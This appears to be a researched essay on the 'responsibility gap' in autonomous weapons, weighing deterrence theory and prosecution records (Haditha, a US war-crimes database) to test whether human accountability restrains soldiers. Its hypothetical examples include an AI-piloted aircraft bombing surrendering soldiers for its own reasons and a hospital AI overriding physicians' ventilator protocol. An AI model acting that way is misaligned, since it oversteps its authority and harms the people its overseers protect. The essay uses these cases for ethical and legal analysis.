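# Does human accountability deter harm? War, policing and the responsibility gap in AI

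## The responsibility-gap argument and the human record it assumes

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes serious harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The idea comes from philosophical work in the early 2000s on machines that learn. It is best known from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Critics of these weapons argue that it is wrong to kill with a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths. Part of the argument's force comes from a contrast with human soldiers and police officers. The critics assume that soldiers and officers are held responsible for unlawful killings, and that they hold back because they expect to be.

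The argument is still current in diplomacy. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. The report's headline, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, quotes a short form of the argument.

### A column of surrendering soldiers

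The standard case comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). A commander sends up an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, and it bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine attacked with full information and for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. Killing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime, but if we also assume that nobody ordered the attack or could have foreseen it, whom should a court try?

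The programmers seem the obvious people to blame, since a weapon is not supposed to do this. Blaming them is fair if they were careless. But Sparrow argues that if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who deploy it anyway take over the responsibility. A system that learns from its surroundings may also come to make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

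In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias explains why a maker's usual responsibility for a machine breaks down when the machine learns. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control, even if that manual is only common knowledge. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because candles don't explode in normal use. Nobody can list in advance everything a learning machine will do in normal use. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that uses reinforcement learning, which improves its software through trial and error while it works. The lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting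 times will eventually reach a minimum, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a given morning. The designer has to permit errors because they are part of how the lift learns.

That leaves the officer who launched the weapon. Armed forces prefer this answer, which has a precedent in artillery. When shells land off target, the officer who decided to fire remains responsible because they accepted the risk. Sparrow allows this analogy for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails for one that chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence the choice but don't determine it. The more the machine decides, he argues, the greater the danger of punishing someone for a decision they did not control.

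*Mind the Gap* (2015), published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, reaches much the same conclusion on legal grounds. A commander who deploys the weapon intending to kill surrendering soldiers commits a crime, but usually not if the commander had no reason to expect the killing. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control. On the report's analysis, it offers little help because it presupposes a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one.

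Sparrow considers whether an intelligent weapon could itself be punished, by docking its wages, confining it or destroying it. He argues that none of this would count as punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, so that they would feel they had seriously wronged it if they later found it innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of building it, to fight without losing soldiers.

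Sparrow compares the use of autonomous weapons to the use of child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that the adults in charge do not control, yet cannot bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain in a similar position for the foreseeable future, too independent for anyone else to be responsible for their actions and too unlike moral agents to be responsible themselves. He grants that an army can close this gap by holding the commander responsible for everything the weapon does, but says this would be unjust to the commander.

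### The argument in steps

These works have different aims. Matthias wrote about learning machines in general and thought that society could not do without them. Sparrow concluded that sending such weapons to war would be unethical, and Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban them. Together they yield this argument:

1. People can fairly answer only for what they control. Matthias takes this to require that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.
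2. Autonomous weapons will sometimes kill unlawfully in ways that neither their makers nor their users could foresee or prevent.
3. The machine cannot answer for the killing. It cannot suffer punishment, as Sparrow stresses, and it cannot form a criminal intention, as Human Rights Watch adds.
4. So some unlawful killings by autonomous weapons will leave a responsibility gap.
5. An army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths that its weapons cause.
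6. States can and do hold human soldiers to account for unlawful killings, and this restrains the soldiers.
7. So it is wrong to put autonomous weapons in the place of soldiers. People would die with nobody to answer for it, and a restraint that now protects them would disappear.

Premise 5 comes from Sparrow, who accepts that some deaths in any war will be nobody's fault. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to find anyone responsible, and he includes anti-personnel mines among them. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision disrespects them by treating them like vermin, and denies their relatives an answer about who killed them and why. He also argues that if nobody could identify the people responsible for war crimes, prosecutions would lapse, and he expects this to have a disastrous effect on how armies fight.

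Premise 6 is the factual claim, and people who rely on it give it far less attention than the philosophy around it. Sparrow supplies the first half in a single sentence, predicting that if a human had done the bombing in his example, "they would immediately be charged with a war crime". Human Rights Watch is more careful and describes what the law permits. Its report argues that when a soldier commits a crime, there is accountability even if the commander knew nothing, because a court can hold the soldier directly responsible.

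Human Rights Watch states the second half of the premise, that accountability restrains, when it explains why personal accountability matters. It says that punished offenders may be less likely to repeat a crime, and that others who fear the same treatment may hold back. It cites a legal treatise by Dinah Shelton, who reports that deterrence research has found a correlation between the certainty of consequences and fewer offences. That finding is general and includes no figures about soldiers. Harvard Law School put the converse bluntly when it announced the report: "No accountability means no deterrence of future crimes". Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, shares the worry about a gap and counts war-crimes prosecutions among the core sanctions behind the law, but describes them as rare. Evidence is needed to establish how rare they are and what they achieve at that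 rate.

The reasoning about control also applies beyond weapons. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) turned a version of it into a theorem about groups of people and AI agents, meaning software that plans and acts with little supervision. They begin with a hospital system that reallocates ventilators against the physicians' protocol, after which a patient dies. Among their conditions for legitimate accountability are that no participant's share of responsibility may exceed what that participant could foresee, and that the shares must add up to the whole. The more autonomous the agents, the less anyone can foresee, and at some point the permitted shares fall short of the total. Within their formal model, Tibebu and Shemtaga proved that if humans and agents influence one another in a loop, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals can meet all the conditions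 past a certain threshold of autonomy. Adding oversight or auditing without reducing autonomy does not help. By contrast, they write, every earlier system since Roman law assumed that some identifiable agent could bear responsibility for any serious outcome. The theorem does not address how often those systems actually held anyone responsible.

### Responsible, punishable and punished

The phrase "holding someone responsible" covers three things that often occur separately. A person is responsible for a harm if others may rightly blame them for it. They are liable to punishment if they also meet the conditions that the law sets. They are punished only if someone actually imposes a sanction, which can range from a reprimand to prison.

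If a commander launches an autonomous weapon near a village after disregarding a report that it misidentifies people, and it kills villagers, most of us would call the commander responsible for the deaths. Legal liability is less clear. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) explains that lawyers have not settled whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Even a commander who is plainly liable will go unpunished if no one reports the deaths or no prosecutor takes the case. This loss of cases at each stage between an alleged offence and a sentence is called attrition.

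Premises 1 to 5 are about whom it would be fair to blame or punish. Premise 6 is also about whom states do punish. These two questions are easy to confuse, especially because the argument goes by several names. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, which fits Sparrow's reasoning well but could be misread as a complaint that criminals go unpunished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The last concerns people's care for their duties before anything goes wrong.

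Accountability is broader than punishment. People are accountable when they must explain their conduct to a person or body that can impose consequences, such as a criminal court, a disciplinary board, a judge in a civil suit or a parliament.

### What accountability is for

People want five things from accountability. One is deterrence, which means preventing harm through the expectation of a sanction. Specific deterrence restrains the offender who was punished, and general deterrence restrains others. Deterrence is thought to depend heavily on the certainty of punishment, which is the probability that an offence leads to a sanction, as distinct from the sanction's severity or speed.

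Accountability may also serve as retribution, giving offenders the punishment they deserve whether or not this prevents anything. Condemnation is a related but separate purpose. When a court convicts, it publicly declares that the killing was wrong and that the victim's life counted, even if the sentence is light. Human Rights Watch treats the two together and adds that naming individual culprits spares whole peoples from collective blame, which can encourage revenge.

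Accountability can also repair the victim's loss, chiefly through compensation. This can fail even when no autonomous weapon is involved. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, the passengers' heirs could not sue the United States, because American law shields the government from claims over combat. Human Rights Watch considers a fund that would compensate victims of autonomous weapons without assigning blame, as no-fault schemes do for people injured by vaccines, but rejects it as a substitute for accountability.

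The fifth function is to teach the institution. Dickinson recommends what she calls administrative accountability for this purpose: inquiries, discipline and reforms inside the armed forces and the wider bureaucracy. These do not require proof of criminal intent. They can lead to both a sanction for one officer and new procedures for everyone, and the officials who run them may internalize the rules and spread them. But a process can serve one of the five functions without serving the others. For example, an inquiry that rewrites a targeting procedure but names nobody may save lives in the future without giving anything to people already bereaved.

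### The weapons, the rules and the guilty mind

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A decision-support system is even less autonomous. It is software that proposes or ranks targets or suspects while a person formally makes the decision.

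A human can be formally in control of a weapon but have little real say in what it does. In 2007, Sparrow described a cockpit display on which software marks each approaching object as friend or foe, and the pilot has only seconds to act on the marking. He asked whether the pilot is still responsible for the result if the marking is wrong. Dickinson reports that more than 30 countries use weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Human intervention can be almost as limited with these weapons, because the operator often has only a brief moment to accept or reject what the system is about to do. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is so limited that it makes no real difference.

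The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and they protect those who have surrendered. They allow some attacks that kill civilians, but prohibit any in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. States must prosecute the gravest breaches, and since the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, prosecutions have targeted individuals. The tribunal there declared, "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Human Rights Watch accepts that it would be relatively easy to hold a state responsible for what its autonomous weapons do, so the gap is in holding individuals responsible. Governments in the UN talks have agreed, as Bo and colleagues record, that humans must retain responsibility because accountability "cannot be transferred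 to machines", but they have left open how this is to work.

A crime normally requires both a harmful act and a guilty mind, or mens rea, which is the intent, knowledge or recklessness specified for that offence. A gunner who shells a hospital on purpose commits a war crime, but one who shells it after an honest misreading of the map probably does not, even if just as many patients die. In Human Rights Watch's analysis, a machine can perform the act but can never have a guilty mind, so people looking for a culprit turn to the humans around it.

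### The baseline comparison

An autonomous weapon would do work that a human now does. The accountability lost is therefore the difference between what happens after that human kills unlawfully and what would happen after the machine did. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has used this baseline comparison to object to the responsibility-gap argument, though others have since disputed his objection.

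If, to use invented numbers, states punished someone for ninety of every hundred unlawful killings by soldiers, then handing the soldiers' work to machines that nobody can punish would remove a great deal of punishment. If states punished someone for only two, it would remove much less, though two well-publicised trials might still frighten thousands of other soldiers into obeying the rules. Comparing soldiers with machines therefore requires evidence of how often a killing leads to an investigation, a charge and a sanction, and whether anyone behaves differently as a result.

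War and policing are the places to look for evidence on whether accountability deters harm. In both, the state arms people and authorises them to kill within limits, and critics of autonomous weapons object to machines in both roles. The limits are tighter for police, because human rights law permits them to use lethal force only as a last resort, to protect life, and in proportion to the threat. Both fields also have bodies with a duty to investigate, whose files give researchers cases to count. The conditions for accountability differ a good deal, however. On a battlefield witnesses scatter, and a prosecutor who wants to know what a commander knew typically needs internal documents from the army under suspicion. A police killing more often happens in a country at peace, with a body, an officer named on the duty roster and a court in the same town. If the state can hold its own agents to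 account for killing, it should be able to do so in policing.

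## How punishment is supposed to prevent harm, and what prosecution rates can show

The belief that accountability restrains soldiers and police officers is an application of deterrence theory, which the philosopher Cesare Beccaria set out in 1764 and Jeremy Bentham extended a generation later. Both thought that punishment prevents more crime when it is more certain, severe and swift. Most research since then has been on thieves, drivers and gang members, so it is only an indirect guide to how the threat of punishment affects soldiers and police officers.

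### From one offence to another person's choice

Punishing one person deters another only if several things happen in order. Somebody must notice the offence and report it. An investigator must identify a suspect, a prosecutor must bring a charge, and a court or disciplinary board must impose a sanction. Other people in the offender's position must hear about the sanction and conclude that the same could happen to them. Finally, one of them must have the chance to commit a similar offence, think of the risk and decide against it.

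The economist Gary Becker turned this last step into a formula in 1968. As Entorf explains in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (2012), a person in Becker's model offends if the benefit is greater than the expected sanction, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. Entorf's example is a driver who can pay 3 euros for a parking space or park without paying and risk a 20-euro fine. If inspectors catch one such driver in ten, the expected fine is 2 euros, and a driver who thinks only about money won't pay for the space. People also tend to give less weight to a cost that lies years ahead, so the formula needs a third factor:

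*expected sanction = probability × severity × discount for delay*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police officer is tempted to beat a prisoner and faces a 5% chance of a five-year sentence that would begin four years after the beating. The officer gives a punishment 20% less weight for each year it is delayed, so this sentence counts for 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of its full value. The expected sanction is 5% of 60 months, or 3 months, which the delay reduces to about 1.2 months. Doubling either the probability or the sentence doubles this figure, so the formula in its simplest form gives no reason to prefer certainty to severity.

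Certainty gains an advantage over severity if the officer also gives less weight to the later years of the sentence because they are further off, as the right-hand column shows.

| Change (invented numbers) | Whole sentence discounted from its start | Each year of the sentence discounted separately |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2 months | 0.8 months |
| Double the probability to 10% | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
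| Double the sentence to ten years | 2.5 months | 1.1 months |
| Halve the delay to two years | 1.9 months | 1.3 months |

Doubling the probability still doubles the expected sanction, while doubling the sentence now adds only a third to it. Entorf reports research suggesting that offenders discount the future unusually steeply, which would widen the difference. The criminologist Daniel Nagin offers another explanation in *Deterrence*: people who are arrested can lose their friends' respect and their standing at work, whatever sentence follows. More arrests lead to more of these losses, but longer sentences may not. He is less sure that faster punishment deters more, because someone facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

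The factors also depend on one another. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, point out that extra severity may achieve little when certainty is low. If the chance of punishment is one in a thousand, five more years in prison add less than two days to the expected sanction, even before discounting for delay.

The certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. If a case has an even chance of surviving each of five stages, from report to sanction, only about 3% of offences end in a sanction. The stage at which most cases drop out can also change over time. In Germany, Entorf reports, the share of suspects whom courts convicted fell from 64% in 1981 to 42% in 2008. By then prosecutors accounted for 87% of dismissals, up from 67%, so a study of judges' decisions alone would have missed most dismissals.

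### The evidence on certainty and severity

Entorf cites a review of 20 studies from several countries. In the median estimate, a 10% rise in the probability of punishment was associated with about 7% less crime, and a 10% rise in severity with about 4% less. A later review, Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher sanctions.

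Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors pursued much longer sentences for gun crimes, with no apparent effect on homicide. Two studies looked at young people in the United States who had reached the age at which they face adult courts. Neither found a convincing fall in offending, although young men in one study thought jail had become more likely. Under California's "three strikes" law, people who risked 25 years or more for their next serious offence had about 20% fewer arrests than a comparable group. The fifth study, a randomised trial on unpaid fines, found that the threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay.

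Nagin concludes that the first months of prison deter more than the last years. Most of the studies measure the effect of lengthening sentences that are already long. They are weaker evidence about people who currently face almost no punishment, for whom a modest sanction might make a larger difference.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of more prison time does deter crime. Entorf describes an Italian pardon that released prisoners on condition that they would serve the rest of their old sentence if they reoffended. Each additional month left on that sentence was associated with a 1.2% lower propensity to reoffend. But when Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, reproduced several studies of incarceration, its reviewer judged that, at current levels of punishment, the prospect of more prison time generally deterred "not much" crime.

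The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is stronger, but narrower than the usual summary suggests. Nearly all of it concerns the chance of getting caught, and much of it concerns police officers whose visible presence discourages people from attempting crimes. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on officers in the street, changed less. When researchers in Minneapolis roughly doubled police patrols at randomly chosen high-crime locations, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin therefore narrows the claim to say that the certainty of apprehension deters crime. He adds that this research does not show whether making prison more certain after an arrest also deters it.

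That qualification matters for the responsibility-gap argument, whose proponents worry about the stages after an offender has been identified. The few trials at those stages have had mixed results. The one with unpaid fines succeeded, but the evidence is less favourable for Project HOPE, a Hawaiian scheme that punished every probation violation with an immediate but short jail term. A 2016 trial of this approach at four other sites produced negative evidence, according to *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, though advocates continued to promote it.

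Punishment can also increase crime. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, 2025) identifies 13 ways in which punishment may influence crime, eight of which would increase it, and describes the evidence for many of them as mixed. On specific deterrence, *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) combined 116 studies and found that custody has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it, compared with sanctions such as probation. Organisations may respond differently from individuals. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 58 studies of corporate crime and found that regulatory policy was the only single strategy with a significant deterrent effect on companies, though that result was inconsistent.

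### The risk people think they run

The officer in the example cannot know that the probability of a sanction is 5%, so the officer's choice depends on the perceived risk. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) compared what 1,500 people in 54 urban counties believed about punishment with actual punishment there, and found that the two did not correspond. People with more at stake may be better informed. Studies summarised in *Deterrence Perceptions* (2021) found that young people and offenders judged the penalties for common offences, such as marijuana use, more accurately than average citizens judged penalties in general.

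Publicity can matter more than enforcement. In Stockton, California, special patrols raised drink-drivers' risk of arrest nearly tenfold. *Using Computer Models to Predict Prevention Policy Outcomes* reports that alcohol-related crashes fell after the news media covered the higher risk, then rose again when the coverage faded, even though the patrols continued. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) found that people who had recently been arrested thought another arrest more likely, but that this effect also declined with time.

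Mears and Stafford stress that people also learn from offences that go unpunished. If everyone in a platoon knows about a killing that nobody investigated, they may reasonably think the risk of punishment is lower than official statistics suggest. A few prominent trials could have the opposite effect. Entorf quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. A tiny risk of prosecution might therefore restrain nobody or a great many people, and the formula cannot be used to predict which.

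### Which harms a threat can reach

Threats of punishment are most likely to prevent harms that people plan. An interrogator who tortures prisoners over several weeks has time to consider the consequences, but may respond by hiding the evidence instead of stopping. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* describes how drug offenders find ways to avoid detection while continuing to offend.

People who are panicked or angry are less able to weigh the consequences of what they do. *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009) analysed 700 studies of deterrence. Entorf's later survey breaks the results down by offence, using a measure of how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A value below about −2 usually counts as evidence that a threat reduces crime. The median was about −2 for speeding, tax evasion and fraud, but −0.5 for sexual assault and zero for manslaughter.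 Deterrence may still work on violence. *The Effect of Police on Crime* (Chalfin and McCrary) corrected for errors in the data on police numbers in American cities and found that police reduce violent crime more than property crime.

Entorf also notes that people angered by an injury sometimes retaliate against bystanders. A soldier who fires on villagers after a friend's death may be reacting this way, and may never think about a trial years later. Defenders of Becker's model reply that people under pressure rely on rules of thumb they learned earlier, when they did consider the consequences. If so, the threat of punishment would have to work mainly through training and habit.

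Honest errors are even harder to deter, because people don't choose to make them. The prospect of blame may make an officer check a map twice, but it may also make the officer hide a mistake that others could have learned from.

Soldiers acting under orders have a choice, but both options put them at risk. In *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory* (2025), Mears and Stafford criticise the classical theory for neglecting what people lose and gain by obeying the law. If a superior orders a soldier to shoot captives, obeying the law means disobeying the superior. Suppose that refusing would almost certainly bring two months in a military prison, starting that night. On the invented numbers above, that outweighs the 1.2 months expected for the crime. Group loyalty can have the same effect, since comrades can immediately shun someone who refuses to join in or who reports them. In such cases, it may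 be more effective to threaten the person who gives the orders.

### What a low prosecution rate shows

Suppose two armies each receive 100 allegations of unlawful killing and convict two soldiers. In the first army, 90 of the allegations concern lawful attacks or events that never happened, and no unlawful killing goes unreported. Its courts punished two of ten offences, or 20%. In the second army, all 100 allegations are true and another 300 unlawful killings go unreported. Its courts punished two of 400, or 0.5%. Both armies have a published conviction rate of 2%, but the certainty of punishment is 40 times higher in the first.

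Reporting can also change while behaviour stays the same. If an army opens an office where villagers can safely complain, allegations may rise faster than convictions, which lowers the conviction rate. An army that refuses to log weak complaints can raise its rate without punishing more people. The institution under suspicion often decides what counts as an allegation, when to open a file and who may read it. Lists compiled by journalists or human rights groups provide a check on its records, but they too contain unproven claims.

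Successful deterrence makes prosecution figures still harder to interpret. Nagin warns against measuring the risk of apprehension by arrests per reported crime, because this leaves out everyone who saw the risk and decided not to offend. If an army deterred nearly all planned killings, the few killings left would be those committed in panic or confusion, which are also difficult to prosecute. The army would then have few cases and a low conviction rate, even though the threat of punishment was working.

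A low prosecution rate can still count against the claim that states hold soldiers to account. If independent investigators establish that many killings were unlawful and courts punished hardly any of them, the state has failed to punish, regardless of how that affected other soldiers. To learn whether punishment restrains soldiers, we would need to know how many unlawful killings there would have been without the threat of punishment.

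### Finding the effect of a threat

Nobody can observe that number directly, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group. In early studies, they compared American states to see whether those that punished more had less crime. But as Nagin explains, crime also affects punishment. For example, a wave of robberies can overwhelm the courts, so that a smaller share of robbers go to prison. It then looks as though lenient courts caused the robberies.

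A before-and-after comparison with a control group is more reliable. In the Richmond study, researchers compared the city's gun homicides with those in cities that had similar earlier homicide trends, and compared adults with juveniles inside Richmond. Without these comparisons, they might have credited the longer sentences with a decline that was happening elsewhere too. Sudden events unrelated to crime can also help researchers separate the effect of enforcement from other causes. During terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half, and crime there fell.

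Random assignment can also create the comparison. If a police complaints office assigns cases to investigators at random, some officers will get a strict investigator and others a lenient one. The two groups should be alike in other respects, so a later difference in their conduct is probably an effect of the investigator. This design is better suited to measuring specific deterrence than general deterrence, because colleagues in both groups hear about the same cases. To measure general deterrence, researchers would have to compare whole units or districts.

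*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) reviewed 50 controlled evaluations of programmes that combine law enforcement with social services and community action. Crime was 23% lower with the programmes than without them, but only 16% lower in the nine randomised trials, where researchers assigned the programmes themselves. Some of that reduction may come from the services rather than the threat of punishment. *Sanction risk perceptions, coherence, and deterrence* (Barnum, Pogarsky and Nagin, 2021) raises a related problem with research on policing, which usually assumes that people offend less because they perceive a higher risk of punishment, without testing that assumption.

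Governments would not randomly exempt soldiers from prosecution for murder, so studies of international courts compare countries and changes over time. Studies of police discipline can sometimes use random assignment. Both kinds of study need a measure of harm that is recorded the same way before and after a reform. A new complaints system may increase complaints even as officers become less violent, so hospital records of injuries and deaths would be a better measure.

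## What happens to war-crimes allegations, from report to sentence

A war-crimes allegation goes through much the same stages as an ordinary criminal case, but an officer often reviews whether the act could be a crime before a criminal investigation begins. Members of the accused soldier's own armed force make most of the decisions. The first report usually comes from the unit that did the killing. The officer who decides whether to ask for an inquiry may have supervised that unit badly. Military lawyers may have to assess attacks that their colleagues approved, and a general who sends soldiers to trial may still need their comrades to fight.

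Some of this is hard to avoid. Soldiers are often the only people who can reach the scene in time, and an investigator who knows nothing about weapons or tactics will struggle to tell a crime from a mistake. But the arrangement gives almost everyone who handles the case a reason to prefer that no crime took place.

### Haditha

On 19 November 2005, a roadside bomb killed a US marine in the Iraqi town of Haditha. By evening, other marines from his squad had killed 24 Iraqis. *Taming America's Warriors* (Hamm, 2025) follows the case from the first report to the last plea. Hamm is a military historian who served in the Marine Corps for 26 years.

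The marines first shot five people whose taxi had approached just after the blast. Their squad leader, Frank Wuterich, then told his men to treat a nearby house as hostile and to "shoot first and ask questions later". They used grenades and rifles to kill 15 people, including four women and six children, in that house and the next. In the afternoon, Wuterich and another marine killed four men in a different house. The marines said the men had rifles, while relatives said the marines had herded the men together and executed them.

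The allegation nearly failed at the first stage. Around midnight the battalion first reported civilian deaths, wrongly blaming some on the bomb and others on fighting afterwards. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Chessani, did not visit the site until the next afternoon, and then inspected only the damaged vehicle. When two residents came to the base to complain, an intelligence officer dismissed them as insurgent sympathisers. The town council asked in writing for an investigation, which angered Chessani. The Marines eventually paid $41,000 in compensation, enough that a comptroller at a higher headquarters asked why and received the same false account.

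An investigation began about three months after the killings, and only because of people outside the Marine Corps. An Iraqi who was visiting relatives had filmed the bodies, and his video reached Tim McGirk, a reporter for *Time*. McGirk sent questions to the battalion, where Chessani and three other officers met to plan their answers. In their notes, they objected to the word "killings". McGirk then sent the video to a headquarters above the Marines, and the Army general in command there ordered an inquiry. In a further inquiry, Major General Eldon Bargewell found no large-scale cover-up, but concluded that officers had not acted on several obvious signs that they should investigate. The officers trusted their men, and nobody above them insisted on checking.

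In December 2006 the Marine Corps charged eight marines, four of them with murder. The convening authority, a senior commander, then had to decide which charges should go to a court-martial, or military trial. Lieutenant General James Mattis held that role for most of this period. By then the delay had damaged the evidence, because families had buried the dead without a forensic examination. The relatives who accused the marines of executing the four men had also not seen the shooting. Mattis dismissed the charges against Justin Sharratt, who had shot some of the four men.

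The case against another marine, Stephen Tatum, depended on his state of mind. A fellow marine testified that he had warned Tatum that a room held only women and children before Tatum killed them. Tatum described a dark, noisy, dusty house where he heard others firing and assumed there was a threat. The officer who heard the evidence had no doubt that Tatum had killed people, but could not establish that he had broken the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire. Mattis reduced the murder charges to involuntary manslaughter. On the day Tatum appeared for trial, prosecutors dropped the case in return for his testimony against others. They had already made the same deal with a sergeant who admitted that he and Wuterich had discussed lying to investigators.

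The four officers faced charges over what they did after the killings. Mattis dismissed two of the cases, and a court-martial acquitted a third officer. In the case of Chessani, the battalion commander, a lawyer who had worked on the Bargewell inquiry had also sat in on Mattis's meetings about the prosecutions. The judge dismissed the case because this created an appearance of unlawful command influence, meaning improper pressure by a commander on a trial. The rule against such influence exists to protect soldiers from their superiors. Chessani retired without losing rank.

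Wuterich's trial opened in January 2012, six years after the killings. Prosecutors had spent more than two years fighting the broadcaster CBS in court over unused footage from an interview he gave. During the trial he pleaded guilty to a single count of negligent dereliction of duty, under a deal that ruled out jail. The judge said it was hard to imagine a worse case of that offence, and reduced him to the rank of private. Nobody went to prison for the killings. Such cases can move faster. When marines killed civilians at Son Thang in Vietnam in 1970, Hamm notes, the Corps reached the final verdict six months after the killings.

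### Counting American cases

The outcome at Haditha prompted reporters for the *New Yorker* podcast *In the Dark* to ask whether it was typical. They spent four years collecting cases and suing the armed forces for records. The Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024) presents the largest known database of possible American war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan, which they compiled from this work. The database contains 781 cases with more than 1,800 alleged victims.

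The reporters looked for cases comparable to Haditha: violence by US service members, or deaths in their custody, that the military took seriously enough to investigate. They excluded nonviolent offences such as theft. They also excluded killings by drone strikes, because the military doesn't typically treat these as crimes. The database therefore cannot show what happens after drone strikes, the killings that most resemble an attack by an autonomous weapon.

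Investigators dismissed at least 65% of the 781 cases because they did not believe a crime had taken place. They classed the shooting of drivers who approached checkpoints too fast as an acceptable use of force, and attributed deaths in one prison camp to natural causes. Some of these decisions were probably right, but the database does not show how many. Other dismissals are harder to explain. Several soldiers came home and told women, health workers or job interviewers that they had murdered civilians or prisoners, but investigators said they could not substantiate the claims. *He Confessed to an Afghanistan War Murder* (Turse, 2026) reports a similar case, in which an Army veteran confessed at a police station in California and the military promptly closed the file.

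In 151 cases, or 19%, investigators found probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime, broken the rules of engagement or used force without justification. The reporters identified 572 alleged perpetrators in these cases, and 130 of them, or 23%, were convicted. Fewer than one in five appear to have received any confinement, and the median term was eight months. Commanders dealt with many of the others themselves, through extra duties, demotions or reprimands. John Roman, a criminal-justice researcher who analysed the data, said civilian conviction rates for such serious offences are far higher.

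The 19% and 23% cannot be multiplied to show that about 4% of allegations end in a conviction, because the first is a share of cases and the second is a share of people. If the 130 convictions came from 130 separate cases, somebody was convicted in 86% of the cases that investigators judged criminal, but if they came from, say, 20 cases with six or seven convictions each, the figure is 13%. A single case can also include several incidents, and the published totals do not give the number of suspects in the cases that investigators dismissed.

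The nearest available figure for a soldier's risk of punishment is 130 out of 572, but it overstates the risk. It applies only after investigators have decided that a crime probably took place, so it leaves out every offence that nobody reported or believed. Gaps in the records inflate it further, because the armed forces often destroy the files of cases that end in acquittal or dismissal, but keep records of convictions for longer and release them more freely. The reporters listed some outcomes as unknown, and doubt that many of these were convictions.

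Congress has since taken the decision whether to prosecute murder and manslaughter away from commanders. In new cases from the end of 2023, specialist military prosecutors outside the accused's chain of command decide instead. This removes one conflict of interest, but most cases in the database ended before reaching that decision.

### Records that nobody kept

After American soldiers massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the Department of Defense ordered each service to keep a central depository of war-crimes reports. When *In the Dark* asked for these reports, the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, replied that it had found its depository and that there were no records in it.

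The problem continued in later wars. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, searched for allegations from US operations in the Middle East and Africa between 2012 and 2022. It found 47 and could not tell how many others there had been, The Lever reported when the GAO published its findings in February 2024. The headquarters for Iraq and Syria had no records for 2015. Central Command, which oversees the whole region, could not produce its tracking document for 2017, a year of heavy fighting in the Iraqi city of Mosul. Central Command's first search found 37 allegations, and other offices later supplied nine more from its region. In two cases, the surviving records were too incomplete to show whether Americans were responsible.

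Africa Command, the source of the remaining allegation, waited for a formal investigation to finish before deciding whether an allegation was credible enough to report upwards. The auditors warned that this could keep senior officials from learning of allegations in time. No office above the regional commands kept complete records for the whole department. The GAO recommended creating a system to keep them and updating Africa Command's rules. Without such a system, the Pentagon cannot reliably determine whether the total of 47 allegations over 11 years reflects careful conduct or poor record-keeping.

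### How Israel investigates its soldiers

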